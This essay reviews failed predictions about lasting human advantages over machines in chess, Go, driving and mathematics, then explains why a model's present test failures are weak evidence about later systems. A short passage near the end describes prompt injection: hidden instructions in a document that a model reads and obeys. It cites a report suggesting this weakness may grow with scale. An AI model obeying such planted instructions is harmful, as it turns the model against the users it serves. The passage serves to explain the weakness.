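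In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only to play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought programs that could beat anyone might come, but they would be generally intelligent and might turn down a game because they were bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He believed that great chess drew on so much of the mind that nobody could build the chess-playing part by itself.

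The arithmetic seemed to support the belief that humans would keep their advantage in chess. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three for each player) means examining 35⁶ lines of play, or about 1.8 billion. Each further move multiplies the total by about 35.

Dreyfus himself lost to the chess program Mac Hack in 1967. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, after losing to him 4–2 the year before.

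Deep Blue won by searching through huge numbers of positions. Its special-purpose chips examined about 200 million a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At that speed, checking every possible sequence would have covered fewer than seven moves ahead, so the program also used a shortcut called alpha–beta pruning. Once it found one good reply to a move, it rejected the move without examining other replies. At best, this doubles the depth a program can reach in a given time, and Deep Blue's designers reported an average of about twelve moves. At the end of each line, the program scored the position on thousands of features, such as the safety of the king, which the engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters.

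Dreyfus may well have been right about how masters play, but he wrongly assumed that a machine could not beat them without their ability to zero in. Hofstadter's prediction failed for a similar reason, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

### Centaur chess

After his defeat, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player uses a computer. Such a human-computer pair became known as a centaur. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, he wrote that even a weak player with a machine and a good way of working was "superior to a strong computer alone". He said the computer prevented blunders, which left the person free to plan.

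At first there was good evidence that teams of humans and chess programs, known as centaurs, played better than programs alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. As late as 2014, according to the writer Kevin Kelly, centaurs won 53 games at one tournament and programs playing alone won 42.

No single match ended this advantage. People often date its end to December 2017, when Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had played a hundred games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 28 and drawn the rest. AlphaZero had learned chess in a matter of hours by playing against itself. But no centaur took part, so the match showed how fast programs were improving, and left open whether a person could still add something. Correspondence chess provides more direct evidence, because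 players have days for each move and may consult programs. Nearly all games at the top level now end in draws, so whatever the players add rarely wins them a game. (The draws may also mean that both sides are playing almost perfectly, in which case nobody has anything left to add.)

A simple calculation shows why the partnership stopped paying. Suppose that the person sometimes overrules the machine, and that a share *p* of these changes are improvements. If a good change gains as much as a bad one loses, the average benefit is

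p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only when *p* is above one half. In 2005 an experienced player knew where programs went wrong, in blocked positions for instance, and could overrule them mostly in those places. As programmers fixed these weaknesses, *p* fell. The player could have stayed exactly as good as before and still have become a liability.

The idea has since spread from chess to other work. In July 2026, *Enter the centaur* (Thomas, 2026) applied the name to the way mathematicians were using AI. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted such a partnership in 2000. He forecast a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics. Unlike Kasparov, he allowed for the computers to keep improving, and said the age was "unlikely to last for long".

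### Go

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". He added that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after studying the game for a few months.

The case for Go as a lasting human advantage rested on two features of the game. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, so looking four moves ahead means examining 250⁴, or almost four billion, lines of play, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Go positions are also much harder to score. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but in Go all the stones are alike, and whether a group survives can depend on stones at the other end of the board.

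Go programs improved slowly until 2006, when programmers began to score positions by playing out many partly random games from each one and counting the wins. By 2013 the program Crazy Stone could beat a professional who gave it a head start of four stones. Its author, Rémi Coulom, guessed in 2014 that an even match was perhaps ten years away. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Coulom's guess, made after watching the programs improve, was wrong by about eight years, compared with about eighty for Hut, who had emphasised how bad the programs were.

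AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks. The first estimated which moves a strong player would consider, so that the search could ignore nearly all the others. The second estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position, which nobody had managed to do with hand-written rules. AlphaGo searched from the promising moves, judged the resulting positions using the second network and quick trial games, and spent more time on the lines with better results. DeepMind reported that it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

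The first network did something close to what Dreyfus meant by "zeroing in". He was right that zeroing in mattered, at least in Go, and that programmers could not write it down as rules, but he had not expected a machine to learn it.

### Driving

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, two of the economists behind the routine-task hypothesis, used driving as an example of what computers could not do. They considered a driver turning left across oncoming traffic and wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce his behaviour. The driver has to take in the road, the signals, the other cars and perhaps a child on the pavement, and he cannot say how he combines this information.

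Driverless vehicles improved soon afterwards. In March 2004 the best entrant in a desert race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, managed about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, though they met no oncoming traffic. These were the driverless cars that appeared two years after the original paper on routine tasks, and Susskind concedes in a footnote that such early cars had a low level of autonomy. By 2010, however, Google's cars had covered 140,000 miles, much of it on public roads, with a person ready to take over.

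Optimists then made the opposite mistake and expected self-driving cars too soon. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence when he reached driving age about four and a half years later. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. None of this happened. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after one of Cruise's cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

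These forecasts were dynamic assessments, based on several years of very rapid improvement. They went wrong because a driverless car can look nearly finished while it is still far from safe enough. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 10,000 miles. It will complete 999 out of 1,000 ten-mile trips without one, which will impress anyone who rides in it. But Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for each road death. If every serious mistake risked a death, and engineers doubled the distance between mistakes every year, they would need more than thirteen years to get from 10,000 miles to 100 million.

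Showing that a self-driving car is safe enough takes a great deal of driving. If deaths occur at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about exp(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. Researchers at RAND used this method in 2016 and found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. Google's cars had driven fewer than two million miles at the time.

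Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By April 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in several American cities. Robotaxis are now common in some places and absent from others, as Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* illustrates by comparing the Bay Area with Boston.

Waymo's cars turn left across traffic without a complete set of rules. They use cameras, radar and lasers to build a picture of the road, compare it with a detailed map, and use neural networks trained on recorded driving to predict what other road users will do. Remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck, and the company opens service only in areas it has mapped and tested. Waymo therefore solved the problem partly by making it easier, as warehouse firms did for their robots. Levy and Murnane were wrong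 about the obstacle, although their book could have led readers to infer, correctly, that taxi drivers' jobs were safe for at least another fifteen years.

### Research mathematics

Some philosophers thought they had a proof that people would always have an advantage over machines in mathematics. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. John Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that this sentence is true, so the human mind cannot be a machine that follows such rules. The usual reply is that people can see only that the sentence is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. The argument also does not identify any ordinary open problem that a machine would be unable to solve.

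Working mathematicians made weaker claims, and usually added that things might change. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt listed what he thought stood between AI and good independent research (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). Research problems take months or years, so a system would have to handle long contexts, plan far ahead and stay consistent. He also listed unclear rewards and scarce training data. He wrote that some or all of these obstacles might soon disappear. Later, on an Epoch AI podcast, he was asked for the hardest problem that AI could solve, and offered the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as a good baseline.

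In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946 and concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. OpenAI's models solved ten more major problems by the start of August, and in September they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours, according to *The Economist*'s account in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

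On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that it had posed about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. They estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

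One of these results was a faster way of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and decades of work had reduced the exponent only to about 2.37. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the October result as an exponent of at most 9/4, or 2.25. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework* (therandomarchivist) reports that OpenAI released nine more papers on 24 November, whose results include the exact exponent, the limit that no method can beat. For matrices with 10,000 rows, going from n³ to n^2.25 cuts a trillion steps to a billion, ignoring constant factors. Those factors are so large that nobody has yet found a practical use for the method.

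Four days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* (Singal, 2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its library declared their "full confidence" in the proof. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that he later described those pages as a joke. People soon cut the Lean code to 300,000 lines, and leading mathematicians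 are starting to understand the proof.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how dozens of open mathematical problems were solved within a few months, some by AI alone and others by people with heavy AI help. The essay finds no precedent in the history of science, and its closest comparison is to what professional Go players went through after AlphaGo. Those players could still compete with one another, but once a theorem has been proved, no mathematician can be the first to prove it.

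The systems that did this are language models that write out long chains of reasoning, and they owe little to research on how mathematicians think. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that his own group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and that language models now prove theorems without any of the group's insights. He calls this swallowing the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' name for the finding that general methods with a lot of computing have repeatedly outperformed methods that build in human knowledge.

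### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

By August 2026 AI had solved hard open problems, and sceptics turned to the kind of problem it had solved. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorted the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* focused on the counterexamples. A proof that all objects of some type have a property must cover every one of them, while a single object without the property is enough to refute the claim. A machine that can make and check guesses quickly would therefore have an obvious advantage at finding counterexamples, but much less of one at proofs.

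In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the blog post that The Next Web was reporting on, Gowers (2026) was more careful. He agreed that nearly all the most famous AI results had been counterexamples, but doubted that this was the right way to describe what the models were good at, partly because the category is vague. OpenAI had constructed the first non-sofic group, an infinite structure that finite ones cannot approximate, and called it a counterexample to a conjecture. Gowers thought that few experts had believed the conjecture, so he would call the group an example. Mathematicians proving a general theorem also spend much of their time searching for things, such as a stronger statement that will make an induction work, so being good at finding objects would help models with proofs as well.

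He suggested instead that models know a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they do best on problems that can be solved by trying many fairly standard ideas until one works. He thought people were better, "for the moment", at arguments that require digging deeper into a problem. He expected his post to be interesting mainly as a record of how things stood in early August.

Better evidence arrived less than two months later. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Most of the results were general proofs. The vagueness that Gowers described affects this figure too, but the sorting would have to be badly wrong for counterexamples to be the majority. The sceptics had generalised from a handful of famous cases, and the pattern did not hold in a sample of hundreds.

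The other half of the argument, that models only apply known techniques in new places, is harder to quantify. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that he recognised a favourite trick of his own in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. But the two problems were very far apart, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua says that Claude proved another old conjecture with tools no human mathematician would have thought of using. Even if the description is accurate, it doesn't identify a human advantage, because experts have long won prizes for applying a known technique to a problem where nobody had thought to use it.

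### Claims that gave a reason

Some of these claims rested only on what programs could do at the time. Dreyfus's story of the ten-year-old, Hut's remark about beginners at Go and the talk of counterexamples were all accurate or nearly accurate when people made them. But none included a reason to expect the same weaknesses in later programs, which turned out not to have them.

Most claims that came with a reason also failed, several in the same way. Dreyfus, Hofstadter, and Levy and Murnane each described how people do something and assumed that a machine would have to do it in a similar way. Kasparov's case for centaurs assumed that planning would stay with the human partner. None of these forecasts was more accurate than a simple observation would have been.

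Reasons based on the task were more useful than reasons based on the people who do it. Go has too many moves for Deep Blue's method, and its positions are too hard to score by rule. This is why Go programs remained weak for so long after 1997, and programmers could see from this that they needed a better way to judge positions. A forecaster who had understood this would have taken notice in 2006. Because dangerous events on the road are rare, it was correct to expect impressive demonstrations years before a safe service. Litt's list gave people several things to watch, such as how long a model could work coherently on one problem.

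But correctly identifying an obstacle does little to help predict when someone will overcome it. Hut and Coulom both knew what made Go difficult, yet Hut expected it to take a century and Coulom a decade. Litt's obstacles looked no less serious, but they stopped mattering for hundreds of problems in a little over a year. The comparison also rests on a few famous cases, and it is much easier to tell a good reason from a bad one after the machine has succeeded.

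### The AI effect

In 1996, after Deep Blue had won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realised that it did not. His change of mind is an example of what researchers call the AI effect: once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. Hofstadter had described this effect himself in 1979, when he quoted a rule, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," that he attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

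Claude refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which had resisted mathematicians for almost ninety years. Afterward, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that this was "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. He may well have expected it, but such a statement is much more useful to a forecaster before the event. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, published in August, Borretti confidently predicted such reactions and listed the ways people would explain AI mathematics away.

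Changing one's mind about a test can also be reasonable. People took chess as a sign of intelligence because humans who play it well can usually do other difficult things. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without being able to do those other things. Dreyfus made a similar defence on television in 1997, saying that chess is a closed world, cut off from the rest of life, in which enough calculation was bound to succeed.

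In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, applied this reasoning to their own subject in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem required new ideas, which others then spent years simplifying and teaching to students. A solution was therefore good evidence that understanding had increased. If a company produces solutions in bulk without that work, the number of solved problems can rise without any increase in understanding.

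The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, objected that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the Riemann proof does not answer it. Gowers thinks some mathematicians value understanding as a means to solving problems, while others value solving problems as a means to understanding. He refused to sign the letter because he did not want to tell the first group that their temperament was wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, which people completed without AI, is already too long for any one mathematician to fully absorb.

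The medallists acknowledge that language models can solve major problems in many fields, then argue about what those solutions are worth. Someone showing the AI effect instead uses the low value of the last test to dismiss the next forecast. Whether Deep Blue was thinking hardly matters to a forecaster. The people who said that a machine could not win at chess without thinking made a prediction about chess, and it was wrong. If they now say that the real test is something else, they should name it in advance and say what result would change their minds.

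### Which claims still hold

A collection of failed predictions like this one is bound to make sceptics look foolish, because nobody writes about the predictions that still hold. Unless there is a mathematical proof, a claim that machines will never do something can be refuted but never confirmed, so the list of refuted claims only grows. The share of famous claims that have failed is therefore almost no guide to the share of all such claims that will fail. Critics of the technology are also selective when they cite failed forecasts, such as the driverless cars expected in 2020.

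One remedy is to use tests that people chose beforehand. The Riemann hypothesis is a good one because people had for decades named it as a warning sign of very powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this point in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Until the proof, he wrote, one could reasonably wonder whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

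Another remedy is to look at the failures. OpenAI's October results covered 9% of the problems it had posed, or about 6% counting only full solutions. It has not said which of the 4,000 its model failed to solve, so mathematicians cannot tell whether the failures have anything in common.

Not all experts believed mathematics would remain a human advantage. Gowers wrote in 2000 that computers would transform the subject within a century. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, from December 2025, Terence Tao expected AI to sweep through thousands of conjectures within the next few years and to solve a few high-profile ones, a forecast that was, if anything, too cautious.

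Some things that machines still cannot do in late 2026 are not human advantages, because no person has done them either. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and some other famous problems are still open, and Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The article also argues that physics is partly safe from AI because only experiments can decide between theories that are equally consistent. The need for experiments will remain however well machines reason, but it limits what people can learn by thought alone too, and it does not show that people must run the experiments.

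Human professionals still have an advantage in most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and in the tasks that Hong set at Epoch AI. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can also rent a car in Boston and drive it the same day, while robotaxi companies are still expanding one city at a time.

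## Why a failure today is weak evidence about later systems

For most of the advantages people still have over machines, the evidence is that a machine failed a test. The result describes one model, tested with the tools, budget and scoring rule that the testers chose. It is evidence about later systems only if the cause of the failure is likely to last, and several common causes do not last.

### Failures caused by the test

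A model sometimes fails a test of a task it can already do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the programming problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation, and 62.2% with a lot. If the problems it solved with little elicitation were all among those it solved with a lot, then with little elicitation it failed 47% of the problems it could solve. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve a similar problem, and then saw it fail with little elicitation, should lower that estimate only to 0.47/(1 + 0.47), or 32%.

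In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much a larger token budget helps newer models. They let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 use far more tokens than testers usually allow. When a model's working text grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from there. It could submit up to 999 answers to each problem, and in half of the runs the researchers told it whether each answer was right.

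| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget, in points | Gain from resubmitting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
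| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they cannot be added together. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 of its problems. Part of the gain from resubmitting comes from generous scoring, since one correct answer counted even if the model had also submitted many wrong ones. That scoring is reasonable for a program that must pass a set of tests, because the user can run the tests too, but much less reasonable for a medical question, because the patient cannot tell which answer is correct.

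On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. Testing all models at the same small budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, and make progress look slower than it is.

Academic papers have a similar problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models tested in 18,574 papers with the best ones available at the time. The median gap on Epoch AI's capability index was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, about half of the abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21% of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether the testers had switched it on. The 10.45-point gap is partly an estimate, because most papers do not give the date of their tests. The median gap was only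 3.5 points among the 746 papers that do and whose models have a score on the index. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so some of the failures might well recur with the best models.

### Small errors in long tasks

Better elicitation corrects underestimates of what a model can do now. But a model that truly fails at a task can still be close to succeeding, especially if the task is long. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time is ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

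| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this kind of arithmetic to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed because their errors compound. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. Fewer than six halvings can take a model from almost never completing a 100-step task to nearly always completing it.

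The formula also assumes that the model never corrects itself. If a model gets 95% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.5% per step. It then completes 100 steps 61% of the time, instead of 0.6%.

To find out how errors build up, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was getting fewer than half of the totals right.

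This was worse than the formula predicts, because the models became less accurate as the task went on. The researchers then rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that it contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and making the model larger did not help. But the mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

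Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest sum each model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps and Gemini about one per 540. On a test of single steps, they would have scored 99.99% and 99.81%, which most people would treat as equal.

These results also bear on a dispute about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning models offer only an illusion of thinking, because they break down when a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong, so they probably failed at carrying out the plan rather than at working it out. Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, though, and they say that doing it well is necessary but not sufficient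 for long tasks.

### Do agents have a half-life?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same idea to more realistic tasks. The research organisation METR had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and tested agents on them. Ord found that the agents' success rates fell with task length roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If it completes half of all one-day tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

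On this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 32% of the length at which it succeeds half the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 25%, which is fairly close. The length for 99% reliability is about a seventieth of the length for 50%, so an agent that completes half of all hour-long tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

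In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted the curve

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where S is the success rate on tasks of length t, s sets the scale, and k shows whether the risk changes. A k of 1 means a constant risk. Hamilton's estimates for AI models were mostly around 0.6, which seemed to mean that the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task. With k at 0.6, the length for 99% reliability is less than a thousandth of the length for 50%.

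But the same curve can appear when the risk does not fall at all. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate falls by 28% as task length goes from 0 to 10 minutes, but by only 7% from 100 to 110 minutes. The risk appears to fall because nearly all successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates at different task lengths cannot rule out this explanation. Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks to distinguish a real fall in risk from a mix of easier and harder tasks, and found no clear evidence of a real fall for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise, although this depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

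An agent that fails at long tasks may therefore be close to succeeding, but nobody knows how close an agent is to 99% reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is right to complain that we can learn very little about reliability from a 50% success rate. An extrapolation from that rate to the one a bank or hospital needs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### All-or-nothing scores

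A scoring rule can hide progress in a similar way. Suppose a model earns a point on an addition problem only if all five digits of its answer are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%. At 80% per digit it will score about 33%, and at 95% about 77%. Someone who sees only the scores may think the model suddenly learned to add.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent leaps in ability between smaller and larger models. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. On one arithmetic test, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, but the score jumped at 13 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

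In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the leaps came from the researchers' choice of score. When they gave credit for partly correct answers to addition problems, the models improved gradually. Wei and colleagues had already seen something similar on six tasks, where the probability that models gave to the right answer rose while their accuracy was still near chance. But they also pointed out that partial credit could not be the whole explanation, because leaps had occurred on multiple-choice questions too, where no answer is partly right.

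Later research partly supports both sides. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only once a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls below a certain level. They found this even when they used smooth scores. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that loss falls smoothly as models and their training data grow, but abilities appear abruptly and at random. The researchers could bring out an ability early by altering a few attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another.

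Under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple curve as developers add computing power, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on particular tasks is still hard to forecast, even with carefully chosen scores. A score of zero may miss steady progress, or it may come shortly before a real jump in ability.

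Even when performance on a task falls as models get larger, it can recover in models that are larger still. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest announced in 2022, sought tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and awarded prizes to eleven. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested all eleven on Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Performance fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it improved. When the prompt included one worked example, performance on those four tasks no longer declined steadily.

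The researchers' speculative explanation was that each task contained an easier task that distracted the model. In one task, the model must treat 998 + 109 as text and give the first digit. The right answer is 9, but a model that has learned to add may work out the total, 1,107, and answer 1. A smaller model that cannot add will not make that mistake, and a larger one may learn to ignore the sum. But the recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

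### New methods

Developers also improve models in ways other than making them larger. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, could not reliably complete even four steps of Sinha and colleagues' sum when it had to answer immediately. R1, a version of V3 that reasons before answering, could complete more than 100 steps.

A language model passes text through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, which limits how many operations it can do one after another. Theorists have shown that such models need to write out intermediate steps to solve some sequential problems. The limit still applies to a model that has to answer immediately. But when a model can write out its steps, each new token gives it another pass through the layers, so an earlier failure without those steps is very weak evidence about what it can do.

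Reinforcement learning removed another obstacle. Developers had taught models particular tasks with examples written by people, which are expensive to produce when the task is long. With reinforcement learning, a model tries the task itself and is rewarded when it succeeds, so it can practise on problems nobody has written a solution for. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a model trained partly in this way scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath.

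Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement comes from tools, such as programs that run code and check results, rather than from larger models. Even if he is right, users still get a system that can do the work. But his explanation gives a reason to expect slower progress on tasks where no program can check the answer. Erdil thinks many arguments that generative AI has built-in limits would have led to poor forecasts if people had applied them to the AI of 2016.

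### When a failure is strong evidence

Some failures are strong evidence about later systems. The strongest evidence is a proof that the task is impossible, provided the proof's assumptions also hold for the later system. A proof that limits what a model can do in one pass doesn't apply to models that write out their reasoning, which takes many passes.

A flat trend can also be strong evidence, but only if it lasts through very large increases in scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Chinchilla, trained with somewhat more computation, also failed. PaLM, trained with about five times as much computation as Chinchilla, scored above chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. The flat trend would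 have been much more convincing if it had lasted through a thousandfold increase in training computation, with good elicitation and a score that gives partial credit.

The third kind of strong evidence is a cause of failure that persists when developers change their methods. Models' tendency to repeat their own mistakes does not qualify. It persisted as models grew larger but disappeared in the reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

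The best argument that some limits come from the architecture rests on a cause of this kind. Language models learn to produce likely text, and likely text can be false. If this leaves them with a minimum error rate per step, it also limits the length of the tasks they can do. With a minimum of one error in 1,000 steps, and no way to catch mistakes, they would fail about half of 693-step tasks no matter how long developers trained them. Marcus suggests that current approaches may not be able to reduce hallucinations (false statements that models present as facts) or produce models that reason accurately about how the world works.

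The argument would be much stronger if someone had measured such a minimum error rate. GPT-5's error rate on simple sums is about one in 10,000, so the minimum for those can be no higher than that. But real work has harder steps, and their minimum could be higher.

Prompt injection may be a better candidate for a lasting weakness. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads, and the model obeys them. A model that is better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow the hidden ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the report on the contest, singled out prompt injection as a problem likely to keep getting worse as models grow. It was one of the four tasks on which PaLM's results kept declining, although a single example in the prompt reversed the trend.

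### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Hallucination is a good test of the argument about architecture, because language models have always done it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with difficult factual questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%.

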